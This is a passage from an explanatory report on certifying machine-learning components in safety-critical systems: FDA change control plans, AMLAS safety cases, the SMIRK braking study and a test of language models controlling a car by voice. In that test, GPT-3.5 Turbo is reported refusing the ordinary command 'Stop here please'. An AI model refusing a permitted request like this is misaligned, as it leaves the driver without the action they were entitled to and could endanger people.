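Later German projects have involved easier conditions. According to Digitale Schiene Deutschland, the German railway's digitalisation programme, AutomatedTrain covers driverless trips between depots and stations, without passengers and at no more than 40 km/h. The signalling system prevents collisions between trains, so the obstacle detector does not have to. The partners have worked with two prototype trains. Railway International's *Siemens Mobility Achieves Milestone in AutomatedTrain Rail Project* reports tests and demonstrations with one of them, a Siemens Mireo.

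A train travelling at 40 km/h and braking at 1 m/s² stops in about 62 metres, roughly a tenth of the distance safe.trAIn had to cover. At that range, a laser scanner with conventional software may be able to act as an independent monitor.

In another project, RemODtrAIn, staff operate trains in depots remotely, and AI obstacle detection only supports them (Railways Africa, *Consortium Develops Secure Remote Control with AI-based Obstacle Detection for Train Operations*, 2025). Both projects build on safe.trAIn's work but avoid its hardest requirement, replacing the driver of a fast passenger train on an open line.

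### Guidance for spacecraft and ships

The European space standards body, ECSS, has a machine learning handbook, ECSS-E-HB-40-02A. The "40" places it in the software branch of the ECSS engineering documents, beside the general software standard ECSS-E-ST-40. ECSS thus treats machine learning as a special subject within the existing software lifecycle and does not give it a separate lifecycle standard. As a handbook ("HB"), the document gives advice, while ECSS standards contain the requirements that customers write into contracts.

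The classification society DNV, which certifies ships against its own technical rules, has a recommended practice on AI-enabled systems, DNV-RP-0671. This is guidance, so following it is not enough by itself to certify a ship. The gas-transfer study by Vairo and colleagues covered the connection between ship and shore, not the approval of a ship.

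## Models that change after release or were trained by a supplier

The safe.trAIn partners planned to monitor their train in service and use the recordings to retrain its network, but the project only got as far as simulation. EASA's W ends at integration, so it has no stage for monitoring or retraining. It also depends on applicants being able to carry out every step themselves or inspect how somebody else did. They often can't do either if they buy a model that a supplier trained for general use.

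### Drift and retraining

A frozen model keeps giving the same output for the same input, but the inputs can change. Suppose a hospital uses software to find misplaced feeding tubes in chest X-rays, then buys an X-ray machine that produces sharper images. The software may start to miss tubes even though it hasn't changed. Its test reports still correctly describe how it performs on the old images, but they don't cover the new ones.

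Such a decline is hard to notice. If the share of misplaced tubes that the software misses rises from 1 to 2 per cent, somebody has to check about 800 misplaced tubes to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise, at a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. A hospital with four such cases a week would need almost four years. Incident reports are little help. *AEGIS*, a proposal for supervising medical AI after release, points out that the US database of adverse events cannot capture gradual decline, because it is not a reportable event.

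The obvious remedy is to retrain the model on recent data, but EASA's W has no path from operation back to the data or the requirements.

### An operations phase for the W

Christensen and colleagues add this path by borrowing from DevOps, a way of working that joins software development and operation in a continuous cycle of eight steps: plan, code, build, test, release, deploy, operate and monitor. The W covers roughly the first four, and the proposal adds the others.

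It also starts earlier than the W, with a concept of operations, in which customers, developers and everyone else involved agree on what the system should do. From this document, engineers derive the operational domain of the whole system and later the ODD of the learned component. The right arm has a test for each of the three, ending with an acceptance test against the concept of operations. A finding from service can therefore change the operational domain and the ODD as well as the training data. For example, if flight recordings showed a collision avoidance system meeting small drones that its operational domain did not list, the engineers would add drones to that domain and revise the ODD and the component's requirements before collecting data and retraining.

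Monitoring covers both the component and its surroundings. Functional monitoring looks for wrong predictions, corrupted data, timeouts and crashes. Crashes and timeouts are easy to detect, but counting wrong predictions requires knowing the correct ones. Monitoring of the surroundings checks whether conditions are still inside the operational domain and the ODD, and can warn when the system approaches a limit. It covers only the parameters that somebody has listed.

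How fast the cycle can run depends on the development assurance level. A program that recommends films to passengers is at level E, needs no certification and could update itself every week. Christensen and colleagues put the collision avoidance system ACAS X at level B, where every new version needs certification. If a version needs new hardware, installation may take weeks or years, because airlines would wait for scheduled maintenance. Christensen and colleagues therefore suggest a fast cycle, which developers go through in a flight simulator, and a slow one that leads to real aircraft and that only mature versions enter. The network stays frozen between versions.

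For the most critical systems, then, much of the promised continuous improvement would happen before release. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that they have no guidelines for how much data must be sent back from operation or how to transfer it securely, and that how the framework fits with certification is still being investigated. They illustrate the framework with ACAS X but report no system that has completed the whole cycle.

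### Monitoring cars in the field

The ISO/PAS 8800 lifecycle already includes operation, in clause 14. *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles* (Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld, 2026), a master's thesis written with IBM, reproduces the lifecycle closely. After release, the manufacturer monitors the vehicle and keeps checking whether the assurance argument is still valid. If it is not, the manufacturer reviews the safety requirements themselves. For example, if the argument for a pedestrian detector assumes that 1 per cent of driving takes place in fog and field data show 10 per cent, the argument is no longer valid, even if no car has hit anybody.

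This kind of monitoring has to detect more than faults. The thesis cites a 2023 robotaxi incident in San Francisco in which the technical investigation found no hardware or software failure, so a fault log would have been empty.

Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld interviewed 12 specialists about current practice, and six more about their own proposals. Some interviewees knew ISO/PAS 8800, but most of their organisations had no formal procedure for conforming to it. The interviews also suggested that mismatches between standards and real development make verification more burdensome and lead to shortcuts. The sample was small, and at least half of the interviewees worked in Sweden. The specification was also less than two years old, so practice may still catch up.

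Frequent updates would add to that burden. Many car companies build and test software automatically but still have a person approve each release. When a check fails late, ordinary code takes fairly little work to correct, but a learned component may need new data, retraining and another round of verification. Earlier research that the thesis reviews also doesn't settle how to renew a vehicle's official approval when its software changes.

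### Change plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has gone further than the car industry in settling who may approve an update. A manufacturer must generally submit a medical device to the FDA again if a change could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. *AEGIS* reports that the FDA had cleared or authorised more than 1,500 devices with machine learning by June 2026, and that manufacturers generally lock the models after authorisation.

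A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer describe future changes in the original submission. If FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without asking again. The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). It asks for three things, which FDA's 2024 version explains in detail:

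- The description of modifications lists each planned change, says whether software or people will apply it, and says whether it will be the same on all devices.
- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate it and release the update, with acceptance criteria fixed in advance.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all of them together.

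A planned change might be retraining for better accuracy or support for more types of X-ray machine, but the device must keep its intended use. FDA illustrates the limits with hypothetical devices. In one example, software warns hospital staff when a patient becomes unstable, and the plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms. The retrained model can predict instability before it begins, but the manufacturer needs a new submission to advertise this because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. In another, the plan includes the change to a ventilator program, but the manufacturer needs a new submission because it has to determine the correct answers in a different way from the one it had promised. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) reports that the 2025 guidance also explains when a change still needs a new submission, with a flowchart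 and examples.

If an update does not meet its acceptance criteria, the manufacturer must record the failure and not release the update. It may test again only if the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan. A manufacturer that departs from the plan risks having its device seized.

FDA also wants each new version compared with both the previous version and the original device. The comparison with the original prevents small losses from adding up over several updates. Suppose a plan allowed each version to be up to 2 percentage points less sensitive than the one before, in return for fewer false alarms. With only the first comparison, the device might find 80 per cent of cases instead of 90 after five updates, although every version had passed.

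*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes an update to Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. The new version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity (the share of sick patients it identifies) and specificity (the share of other patients it correctly clears). No patient's data could appear in both the training and the test data, and the test set stayed locked. Before release, the developers also had to confirm that the update was no worse than the previous version for subgroups of patients. Keeping the original targets guards against gradual decline, and checking subgroups helps reveal harm to a few patients that an average would hide.

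Such plans are still uncommon. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that 28 of the 168 AI devices that FDA cleared or approved in 2024 had one, and more than half of the 28 were in radiology. In an order of 17 June, FDA (2026) placed quantitative imaging software that uses machine learning and has such a plan in class II, the middle of its three risk classes.

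### One update, step by step

One of FDA's hypothetical devices is software that looks for misplaced feeding tubes on X-rays and puts suspicious images at the top of the radiologist's queue. Suppose it finds 90 per cent of misplaced tubes, and its plan allows retraining if the new version is demonstrably better. The manufacturer adds images from new X-ray machines and retrains the network without changing its architecture. The table sorts the evidence from before the retraining by the steps of the W.

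| Evidence | What survives | What the manufacturer must produce again |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use and requirements | All of it, if the update stays within them | A check that they still suit current patients |
| Training data | Records and labels for the old images | The same checks for the new images |
| Test set | The old cases, if developers have not learned from them | Cases from the new machines |
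| Choice of model | The reasons for it | Nothing, unless the architecture changes |
| Performance, stability, robustness | The old results, as a baseline only | All results |
| Inference model | The conversion procedure | Tests of the converted model |
| Integration | Tests of unchanged interfaces | A test that suspicious images still reach the top of the queue |
| Experience in service | Knowledge of rare cases and of how often they occur | The count of cases handled correctly |

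Suppose the new test set contains 400 misplaced tubes. The old version finds 360 of them and the new one finds 376, or 94 per cent. The manufacturer can be 95 per cent confident that the new version's true detection rate is above about 92 per cent, so the update passes.

The net gain of 16 might consist of 30 tubes that only the new version found, minus 14 that only the old one found. If most of those 14 were in children, the update would be worse for them. FDA asks manufacturers to evaluate high-risk subgroups, but with only 20 children in the test set, a drop from 18 detections to 15 could easily be due to chance.

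Teams may reuse the test set because new cases are expensive, but doing so can inflate the results. If a team tries 20 equally good candidates on the same 400 cases and keeps the best, that candidate will look about 2.8 points better than it is, assuming the candidates' errors are independent. More than half of the apparent improvement from 90 to 94 per cent could arise this way. The FDA therefore asks manufacturers how they will stop their developers from learning about the test set through repeated use.

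The manufacturer checks the results against the criteria, documents them in its quality system and decides whether to release the update. FDA made its decision before the new model existed, when it authorised the plan. If the manufacturer later makes a submission for another change, it has to summarise the updates, but FDA does not intend to review them again. Hospitals may also have a say, since FDA asks whether users will be able to decline an update. For ACAS X, by contrast, the aviation authority would decide on each version.

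Authorising an update procedure in advance works best where fresh test cases are plentiful and somebody can establish the right answer. For example, a radiologist can usually see where a tube ended up. A pedestrian detector with a permitted miss rate of 0.001 needs about 3,000 independent encounters without a miss to test each update, or about 12,000 new encounters a year if it is updated every three months.

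### What a buyer cannot check

If a supplier trains a pedestrian detector for a particular car, the car maker can demand the evidence for each step, and Automotive SPICE is used to assess how such suppliers work. A general-purpose language model is different because its developer didn't build it for a particular vehicle. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, a paper from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, calls assurance of the model itself "upstream" and assurance of its use in the vehicle "downstream". The car maker is responsible for the vehicle but has little influence upstream.

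How many steps of the W remain possible depends partly on whether the car maker can download the model's weights.

| Step | Model that runs on the supplier's computers | Model with downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Possible, but they did not guide the training | The same |
| Data management | Not possible for the original training data | Usually not possible either |
| Learning process management and training | Not possible | Possible only for additional training |
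| Learning process verification | Tests of the outputs | Tests, and analysis of the network's internals |
| Implementation | In the supplier's hands | Possible |
| Inference model verification | Valid only until the supplier changes something | Possible on the car's own hardware |
| Integration | Possible | Possible |

A car maker without access to the supplier's training data cannot show that the data cover the vehicle's operating conditions. It also cannot be sure that a test set is independent, because the supplier may have trained the model on a web page containing the test questions. The car maker lacks the figures needed to calculate a generalisation bound from the training data, but it can still estimate the model's error from a large set of new cases.

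Downloadable weights solve the hardware and version-control problems, but not the data problems. Additional training is an option, but the York paper cites a 2023 finding that even harmless-looking data can change a model's behaviour in unintended ways.

### A language model at the wheel

The York paper applies this to Talk2Drive, an open-source system that lets a driver give a car spoken commands. A speech recogniser turns the command into text, a language model chooses a prepared script, and the script controls the vehicle.

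The paper sets out a safety argument as a diagram of claims and evidence. The top claim concerns the safety of the function within the vehicle. The hazard is delayed steering, which the argument divides by cause. Steering may come too late because the model does not act as people intend, which falls under ISO/PAS 8800, or because the system takes too long to respond, which falls under ISO 21448. For the first cause, the car maker has to select a suitable model, evaluate it and add safeguards. For the second, it needs computers and a model that are fast enough, as well as continuous testing and monitoring.

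To see whether evidence could support these claims, the researchers spoke 30 commands to the system with each of four models. Ten commands were for motorways, ten for intersections and ten for parking. They also compared each script chosen with the one a simple keyword rule would choose.

| Model | Mean delay | Longest delay | Distance covered in the longest delay at 100 km/h | Agreement with the keyword rule |
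|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 4.6 s | 128 m | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s | 126 m | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 5.2 s | 145 m | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.5 s for the model alone | 105 s | 2.9 km | 63% |

The developers of these models have since released newer ones, so the exact delays will soon be out of date. But a faster language model would not be enough, because speech recognition alone took 1.2 to 1.6 seconds on average. A car at 100 km/h covers 33 to 45 metres in that time.

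The agreement figures are weak evidence about safety, because the keyword rule is unreliable. It answers "Please speed up" with a change to the left lane, and all four models did the same. Individual failures are more informative. GPT-3.5 Turbo responded to "Stop here please" by saying that it could not assist with that request. When the driver asked to slow down and move right, the speech recogniser passed an empty text to Claude Opus 4.5, which chose a change to the left lane. Gemini received only the word "you" instead of a request to wait for another vehicle. It correctly chose to stop, but the input gave it hardly any basis for that choice.

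The researchers spoke each command afresh and the recogniser made different mistakes each time, so the models did not receive identical inputs. This makes the test a poor comparison of models, but it does prove, as the researchers say, that such failures can happen. Even 30 commands without a failure would have shown only that the failure rate was probably below 10 per cent.

ISO/PAS 8800 suggests five methods for keeping a model in line with human intentions. Two are forms of testing, which a car maker can do, and a third is an ethical framework. The fourth, value specification, in practice means giving the model written instructions on how to behave, and nobody has shown that this is reliable enough for a vehicle. The fifth, reward modelling, is further training based on human judgements, which is expensive and usually up to the supplier. The paper also found it unclear how a monitor for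 the model would work. For ISO 21448, the recommended controls were easy to name, but the measured delays did not support the claim that steering would be in time.

Some of these failures have simple countermeasures. Conventional code can reject an empty text and treat any answer that is not a permitted script as an error, but it can't check whether a permitted script is the one the driver wanted. The paper adds that, in continuous control, a language model may not represent the situation consistently from one moment to the next. Existing standards don't solve this problem.

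### Driving without a perception component

Even the first step of the W is difficult for an end-to-end driving model, in which a single network turns camera images into steering and braking. The model has no separate component for detecting stop signs, so engineers have nowhere to assign Hawkins's requirement to detect them in 95 per cent of frames. Salay and Czarnecki left such systems out of their analysis of ISO 26262.

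The requirements for the network are then almost the same as those for the whole car, and EASA's distinction between the operating conditions of the system and those of its learned component largely disappears. If the network learns by imitating recorded drivers, the recordings also make up much of its specification, which therefore includes the drivers' bad habits.

The greatest loss with a single network is the ability to divide up a safety target, because the network has no separate channels. BMW could turn its limit of one failure in two million encounters with a partly blocked lane into a much easier target for each of three sensors. The developers of a single network would have to demonstrate the original figure, which takes about six million encounters without a failure. At one encounter every 50 hours, that is 300 million hours of driving. Simulation could supply the encounters, but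 only if the developers closed the gap between synthetic and real images, which safe.trAIn did not do.

Developers can train the network to output the objects it detects as well as steering commands. A tester could then check again whether it detects stop signs. But a network may report a sign correctly without that detection affecting whether the car brakes. Explanations in words, which companies have tried with language models, have the same weakness. To rely on either, developers need evidence that the reported objects or explanations reflect what determines the car's behaviour.

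End-to-end models are also harder to retrain. Updating the sign detector in a modular car leaves the lane-keeping software unchanged, but updating an end-to-end model can change all of the car's driving behaviour, so little of the old test evidence still applies.

### What restrictions, tests and contracts can do

A car maker that cannot inspect a model can still limit what the model can do. In Talk2Drive, the language model could be restricted to passing a lane-change request to conventional software, which checks that the lane is free before it acts. The driver would keep the steering wheel and brake pedal, so nobody would depend on a spoken "stop". A wrong or late answer would then usually be only a nuisance, and the conventional software would have to meet the safety requirement. This is the monitor pattern again, and it works here because a spoken command is a convenience that the car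 can ignore. An end-to-end model drives the car, so ignoring it is safe only if something else can stop the car.

Tests of the whole vehicle don't require access to the training data, and they cover the speech recogniser and the delays. They can support moderate claims, such as a failure rate below one in 1,000 commands after 3,000 successful ones. But drivers can phrase the same request in many different ways, so it is hard to show that the test commands resemble those in later use. The result also applies only to the version the car maker tested.

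A contract can help with the last point. The supplier could agree to keep a fixed version available for the life of the vehicle, announce changes, report known failures and give an independent assessor access to its training records. The York paper leaves open what model providers should owe the safety engineers who use their models, but terms like these would restore some of the evidence that Automotive SPICE assessors get from ordinary suppliers. However, a contract cannot supply evidence that never existed, and a company that gathered its training text from the web without a vehicle in mind has no records of how well the text covers drivers' commands.

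A medical device maker that wanted a change control plan for a model bought from a supplier would have to describe the data and retraining methods behind each future version, which only the supplier knows. If the supplier did not share this information, the device maker could either keep the version it had tested or treat each replacement as a new component and make a new submission.

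## Does following the process show that a system is safe?

A car maker that buys a general-purpose model loses the evidence for several steps of the W. How serious that loss is depends on what completing those steps would have proved.

Software does not wear out, so if the hardware works, a conventional program fails only because somebody made a mistake in its requirements, design or code. Engineers call these mistakes systematic errors, and each step of the V-model helps to prevent or find them. Lifecycle standards are therefore based on the inference that if competent people carry out every step, few systematic errors should remain and the program should be safe enough to use.

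### Mistakes and error rates

There is a simple reason why this should work for conventional software. Suppose a program starts with 200 mistakes, and code review and testing each independently find 90 per cent of them. Two mistakes remain, and the 198 corrected ones normally stay corrected. Aircraft and trains have also relied on software developed in this way for decades, which supports the inference. But the link between the process and actual failure rates remains unproven, as Bearfield and colleagues noted for the railway. Simple functions, experienced engineers and backup systems may explain part of the safety record.

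A learned component makes errors even if nobody has made a mistake. According to the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), such components have significant error rates because sensors never capture everything and because learning is statistical. If the developers of a pedestrian detector correct nearly all the faulty labels in their training data, its miss rate might fall from 3 per cent to 2, but the process gives them no reason to expect 0.001 per cent.

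A good process can still support a smaller claim about how often the component makes errors. If the test images were separate from the training images and somebody checked the labels, the measured error rate of 2 per cent is probably close to the true rate in conditions like those in the test. Someone still has to show that the system is safe with that many errors.

### Safety cases and the six stages of AMLAS

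The main alternative to relying on a process standard is a safety case, in which engineers argue explicitly that a particular system is safe. They state a claim about its safety in a given setting, divide it into smaller claims and support each with evidence. Under a process standard, a test report shows that the team did the testing step, but in a safety case the team must also explain which claim the report supports and why the results are good enough.

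Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, report that standards and regulations already require safety cases in industries such as nuclear energy, medical devices and air traffic control. They set out AMLAS, the University of York's method for writing the part of a safety case about a learned component. AMLAS has six stages, each with an argument template.

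| Stage | Work | Main claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decide which of the system's safety requirements the component has to meet, and where | The component meets these requirements in the defined environment |
| 2. Requirements | Translate them into measurable performance and robustness | The model's requirements preserve the intent of the original ones |
| 3. Data | Specify, collect and check data for development, internal tests and verification | The data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced enough |
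| 4. Learning | Train candidate models, record the reasons for each decision and select one | The selected model passes the internal tests, and the way it was developed is suitable |
| 5. Verification | Test the model on data withheld from its developers, or prove properties of it | The model meets each of its requirements |
| 6. Deployment | Install the model, test the integration and plan monitoring | The component still meets its safety requirements inside the system |

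Most of this work also appears in EASA's W. AMLAS adds an explicit argument, including the assumptions behind each claim. The first template, for example, records the assumption that the engineers responsible for the whole system identified the right safety requirements. That assumption can be wrong. In clinical use, an AI tool for diagnosing prostate cancer correctly reported cancer but marked too little of the affected tissue. Nobody had identified this hazard during design, so the hazard analysis behind stage 1 had to be reopened.

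### One claim and its evidence

Paterson and colleagues illustrate the method with the same stop-sign detector as Hawkins. In stage 5, one claim is that the detector achieves its required score in fog. The template divides this into smaller claims, each of which needs evidence:

- The verification was independent of the development.
- The model passed the tests.
- The test computer is sufficiently similar to the one in the car.
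- The test images are demanding enough for the conditions on the road.

If the team also uses a mathematical proof, it has to show that the fog in the proof sufficiently resembles real fog.

In the example, the evidence comes from DeepCert, a program that adds mathematically modelled fog to the test images and calculates how dense it can get before the network may give a wrong answer. In an illustrative graph, the score falls below the required 0.90 when the fog level exceeds 0.5 on the program's scale. If fog on the road does not normally exceed that level, the team can argue that the detector meets the requirement.

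The template makes it easy to see what is missing. The graph doesn't show how many metres of visibility correspond to a level of 0.5, so somebody has to work that out. The stated aim is also to show that the detector is no worse in fog than a highly competent human driver, but the example compares the detector only with its own threshold and includes no measurements of drivers.

AMLAS identifies the claims that need support but leaves the team to decide how much support is enough. The open questions that Paterson and colleagues list include how to define precise metrics for safety requirements and how to justify the data requirements on safety grounds.

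### SMIRK, an emergency brake with a published safety case

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied all six AMLAS stages to a learned component in SMIRK and published the safety case, code and data. They believed nobody outside the group that developed AMLAS had done this before. SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs only in a driving simulator. The Swedish research institute RISE built it with several engineering companies.

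The project took place while ISO 21448 was still a draft and more than two years before ISO/PAS 8800 was published. But Paterson and colleagues cited it in 2025 as an independent evaluation of their method, and its detailed results are still useful.

SMIRK decides whether to brake in five steps:

1. A radar detects an object and calculates the time to a collision.
2. If less than four seconds remain, a neural network looks for a pedestrian in the latest camera image.
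3. If it finds one, a second network, the monitor, checks whether the object resembles the training data.
4. A few simple rules exclude impossible cases, such as a flying pedestrian.
5. The car brakes with full force.

The monitor is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. It reconstructs familiar objects well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large reconstruction error suggests that the object is not a pedestrian. The monitor then rejects the object, and SMIRK does not brake. Once the monitor has rejected an object, the object stays rejected, whatever later images show.

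The team chose the easiest possible operational design domain: a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with no other traffic, at most one pedestrian and a maximum speed of 70 km/h. A workshop identified two hazards. SMIRK could miss a pedestrian, or it could brake for something else. The limit on false detections is much stricter than the limit on misses, because the driver can still brake if SMIRK misses a pedestrian but has no chance to counteract false braking.

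### Eight simulated people

All the images came from the simulator. The eight human figures were six adults in casual or business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. Each figure appeared in 616 scenarios with different speeds, directions and distances. Five basic shapes, such as cones and cubes, served as objects the car must not brake for.

Three of the figures were used for development, two for internal tests, and three (a businesswoman, the child and the construction worker) for the final verification. Engineers from a company that had not helped develop the model led the verification. The developers also kept images from the same video sequence together when they split their data, so that nearly identical images could not appear in both the training and validation sets.

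The verification set contains 208,884 images but shows only three people. If these three were a random sample of all kinds of pedestrian and the system made no errors on them, it could still fail on up to 63 per cent of kinds, at 95 per cent confidence, because $(1-0.63)^3 \approx 0.05$.

The table shows the main results on the verification set. The limits are those in the written requirements.

| Measure | Limit | Network alone | Network with monitor |
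|---|---|---|---|
| Images with a correct detection, up to 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians, up to 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image, up to 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, up to 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The developers set the network's detection threshold so that false detections stayed within the limit on their own validation images. With new figures and shapes, the network alone produced four times the limit in the internal tests and twice the limit in the verification. Adding the monitor brought false detections back within the limit, but increased the number of missed pedestrians within 50 metres almost eighteenfold.

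### What the averages hide

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, but the last row of the table contradicts this. The written requirement is that 99 per cent of sequences contain no more than one miss, which allows two or more misses in 1 per cent of sequences. The results use a limit of 3 per cent instead. SMIRK had two or more misses in 2.3 per cent of sequences, so it meets the limit in the results but not the written requirement.

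Of the 2,762 additional misses that the monitor caused, all within 50 metres, 2,546 involved the construction worker. He appears in about a third of the images at that distance, or some 31,000, so the monitor rejected him in about 8 per cent of them, which alone exceeds the 7 per cent of misses allowed. The monitor was trained on images of two men and a woman in casual or business clothes, and his work clothes were probably too different from theirs.

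The requirements cover this problem, because reviewers had added one during a formal inspection that SMIRK must identify pedestrians whatever their appearance. But the team chose children as a difficult group to examine more closely, and the results for children stayed within the limits.

The team then tested the complete system in 25 simulated scenarios with a pedestrian and 13 with a basic shape. These covered every pair of listed conditions, and the team repeated them with random changes of up to 10 per cent. SMIRK braked for every pedestrian, including the construction worker in four scenarios, and never for a shape. By the rule of three, 50 pedestrian tests without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is below about 6 per cent.

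Two of the first 25 scenarios ended in a collision. In one, the pedestrian started only 15 metres away, and the car slowed from 11 metres per second to about 3. In the other, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car hit them at almost its full 16 metres per second. Neither counted as a failure, because the test only required SMIRK to start braking. The team measured delay from the moment the radar raised the alarm, so a late alarm would not have shown up.

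Borg and colleagues report many other limits. The simulator contains only scripted objects, so the network has been exposed to few things other than pedestrians. All pedestrians have the same radar signature, and all the shapes share another. The monitor is so unreliable at close range that SMIRK does not use it for objects within 10 metres. The team did not systematically analyse how the safety case would carry over to a real car, but they expected the data and deployment stages to change most.

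The companies were also highly reluctant to attach their names to anything that might suggest liability, so the team largely removed the record of who had contributed what. Borg and colleagues accept that this threatens the validity of their work. An assessor of a real product would want that record, for example to check that the people who verified the model were independent of its developers.

The team produced all 34 documents and other items of evidence that AMLAS prescribes. This did not prevent the mismatch between the two limits or draw attention to the construction worker, but it recorded both in published tables, where readers can find them. A certificate stating that the team had followed AMLAS would not have revealed either problem.

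### The V-model phase by phase

SMIRK's monitor rejected every basic shape in the tests, but this is weak evidence that it would reject a deer or a rolling tyre. The National Academies ran into the same problem when they examined what learned components would require at each phase of the V-model.

On the left arm, engineers would divide the conditions of use into scenarios, such as turning right across a pedestrian crossing. For each scenario and each learned component, they would specify how much training data they need and how it must vary. They can estimate the amount from a learning curve, which shows how the error rate falls as the amount of data grows. If the error rate halves each time the amount of data quadruples, reducing it from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent takes 100 times as much data. Several teams could also write the requirements independently, since close agreement between them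 would be a sign that the requirements are valid.

At the bottom of the V, developers would collect the data and train the components, which must also give the uncertainty of their predictions. If a component predicts with 99 per cent probability that a pedestrian will move to one of a set of places, such predictions must be right 99 per cent of the time. The car can then slow down when the uncertainty is high.

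On the right arm, a separate team with its own data would test each scenario. It would also check whether the component had learned accidental patterns, like the system that distinguished bears from dogs by the snow in the background. Testing by scenario would have helped with SMIRK, where good results for two figures hid worse ones for the third.

A team could carry out every step perfectly and still depend on an untested assumption, because one part of the right arm cannot be completed before release. In an open environment such as a public road, a system will meet things its developers did not foresee, so each learned component needs a detector for novel inputs. Developers can test this detector by leaving some kinds of object out of the training data and checking whether it flags them. The result is valid only if those objects are representative of the novel ones the system will meet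 in use, and the National Academies find that nobody can check this beforehand.

Like Christensen and colleagues, the National Academies therefore want a path from operation back to data and training. They also conclude that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards, because training improves their accuracy in common situations by reducing it in rare ones. They think a better process around today's components would not be enough, because the components themselves need to be redesigned to keep a verified level of accuracy in all operating conditions.

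### How Assurance 2.0 handles doubt

If an argument depends on an untested assumption, the team should at least state that assumption. Assurance 2.0, a form of safety case developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, has an element for this purpose called a defeater, which is a reason why a claim might be false. The team must either answer the defeater or explicitly accept it as a remaining risk.

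For SMIRK, one defeater would be that the monitor may reject people in unfamiliar clothes. The team could address it by reporting results separately for each figure, which would have revealed the problem with the construction worker. It could then retrain the monitor with more kinds of clothing, or accept the risk and document it. The assumption about future novelties is harder to defend because a team cannot fully answer that defeater before release and would have to accept some risk. The ideal in Assurance 2.0 is "indefeasible" confidence, which no credible new information would overturn, but that seems unattainable on a public road.

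Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, applied Assurance 2.0 to an end-to-end driving system from the British company Wayve. Their structure is meant to make it hard to forget anything. It takes the V-model's requirements and testing phases, adds operation, and divides the three into 15 stages. For each stage, the team argues that the people, tools, methods, materials and working environment are suitable, and that it has measured each of these properly. That gives ten smaller arguments per stage and at least 150 in total.

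In the published parts of the case, the evidence that the right people planned the tests includes the test manager's CV and a report that checks the manager's qualifications and experience. For the methods of monitoring cars in the field, the evidence is descriptions and audit reports. This is mostly evidence about the process, arranged as a safety case. It may well be necessary, but a qualified test manager and a successful audit do not show how often the network fails to brake. The published tables also contain no defeaters, so they do not show how the team would answer one.

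Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their current criteria for judging evidence are qualitative and insufficient for complex evidence, and they want to express confidence in numbers. Those numbers would be hard to combine. If the main claim needed all 150 arguments to be sound, and the team were independently 99 per cent sure of each, they could be only 22 per cent sure of the whole ($0.99^{150} \approx 0.22$). Real arguments overlap, and some matter little, so the true figure could be much higher, but nobody can calculate it without knowing how the arguments depend on each other.

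### Checklists and persuasion

Defenders of lifecycle standards can point to SMIRK as well. Keeping the verification data from developers is ordinary process discipline, and testing with new figures and shapes revealed a rate of false detections that had not shown up with the developers' own images. Keeping similar images together prevented inflated results, and an inspection found the missing requirement about appearance. None of this takes special insight into neural networks, and a team without such rules could easily have missed all of it. Because each result is linked to a numbered requirement, an outsider can also see that the limit changed between the requirement and the result.

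Critics reply that a team can satisfy every rule without explaining why the system is safe. Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, criticise a "checklist" mentality, in which a manufacturer simply claims to have complied with the standards. They argue that collecting the documents that standards demand is no longer enough for automated vehicles. In their experience, many people in the car industry still see the safety argument as something to write at the end. They think the V-model encourages this view because it makes requirements look known from the start and does not show how often developers have to go back to earlier stages.

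A safety argument written at the end of development tends to fit the evidence that already exists. A team with 200,000 images of three simulated people will be tempted to make a claim that those images support. Loba and colleagues cite earlier work that links this bias to severe incidents, including some in aviation. They propose starting the argument in the concept phase and revising it together with the system, so that the team can still run new tests or change the design if it finds a gap in the argument.

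Starting a safety argument early does not remove the temptation to write it to persuade. Loba and colleagues give protection from liability as an important reason for having a safety argument, since managers will need to defend their decisions after an accident. A document meant to convince a court may be accurate, but its writers have little incentive to include the strongest evidence against their product. Chen and colleagues add that engineers sometimes draw the diagrams of a safety case to document decisions they have already made.

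Defeaters are meant to counteract this by making doubt a required part of the argument. But the same team usually writes both the defeaters and the answers, so it can choose doubts that are easy to answer. An independent assessor can add harder ones, but only with access to detailed results. An assessor given only the averages for SMIRK would have seen a miss rate of 3.2 per cent, below the limit of 7 per cent, and had no reason to ask about construction workers.
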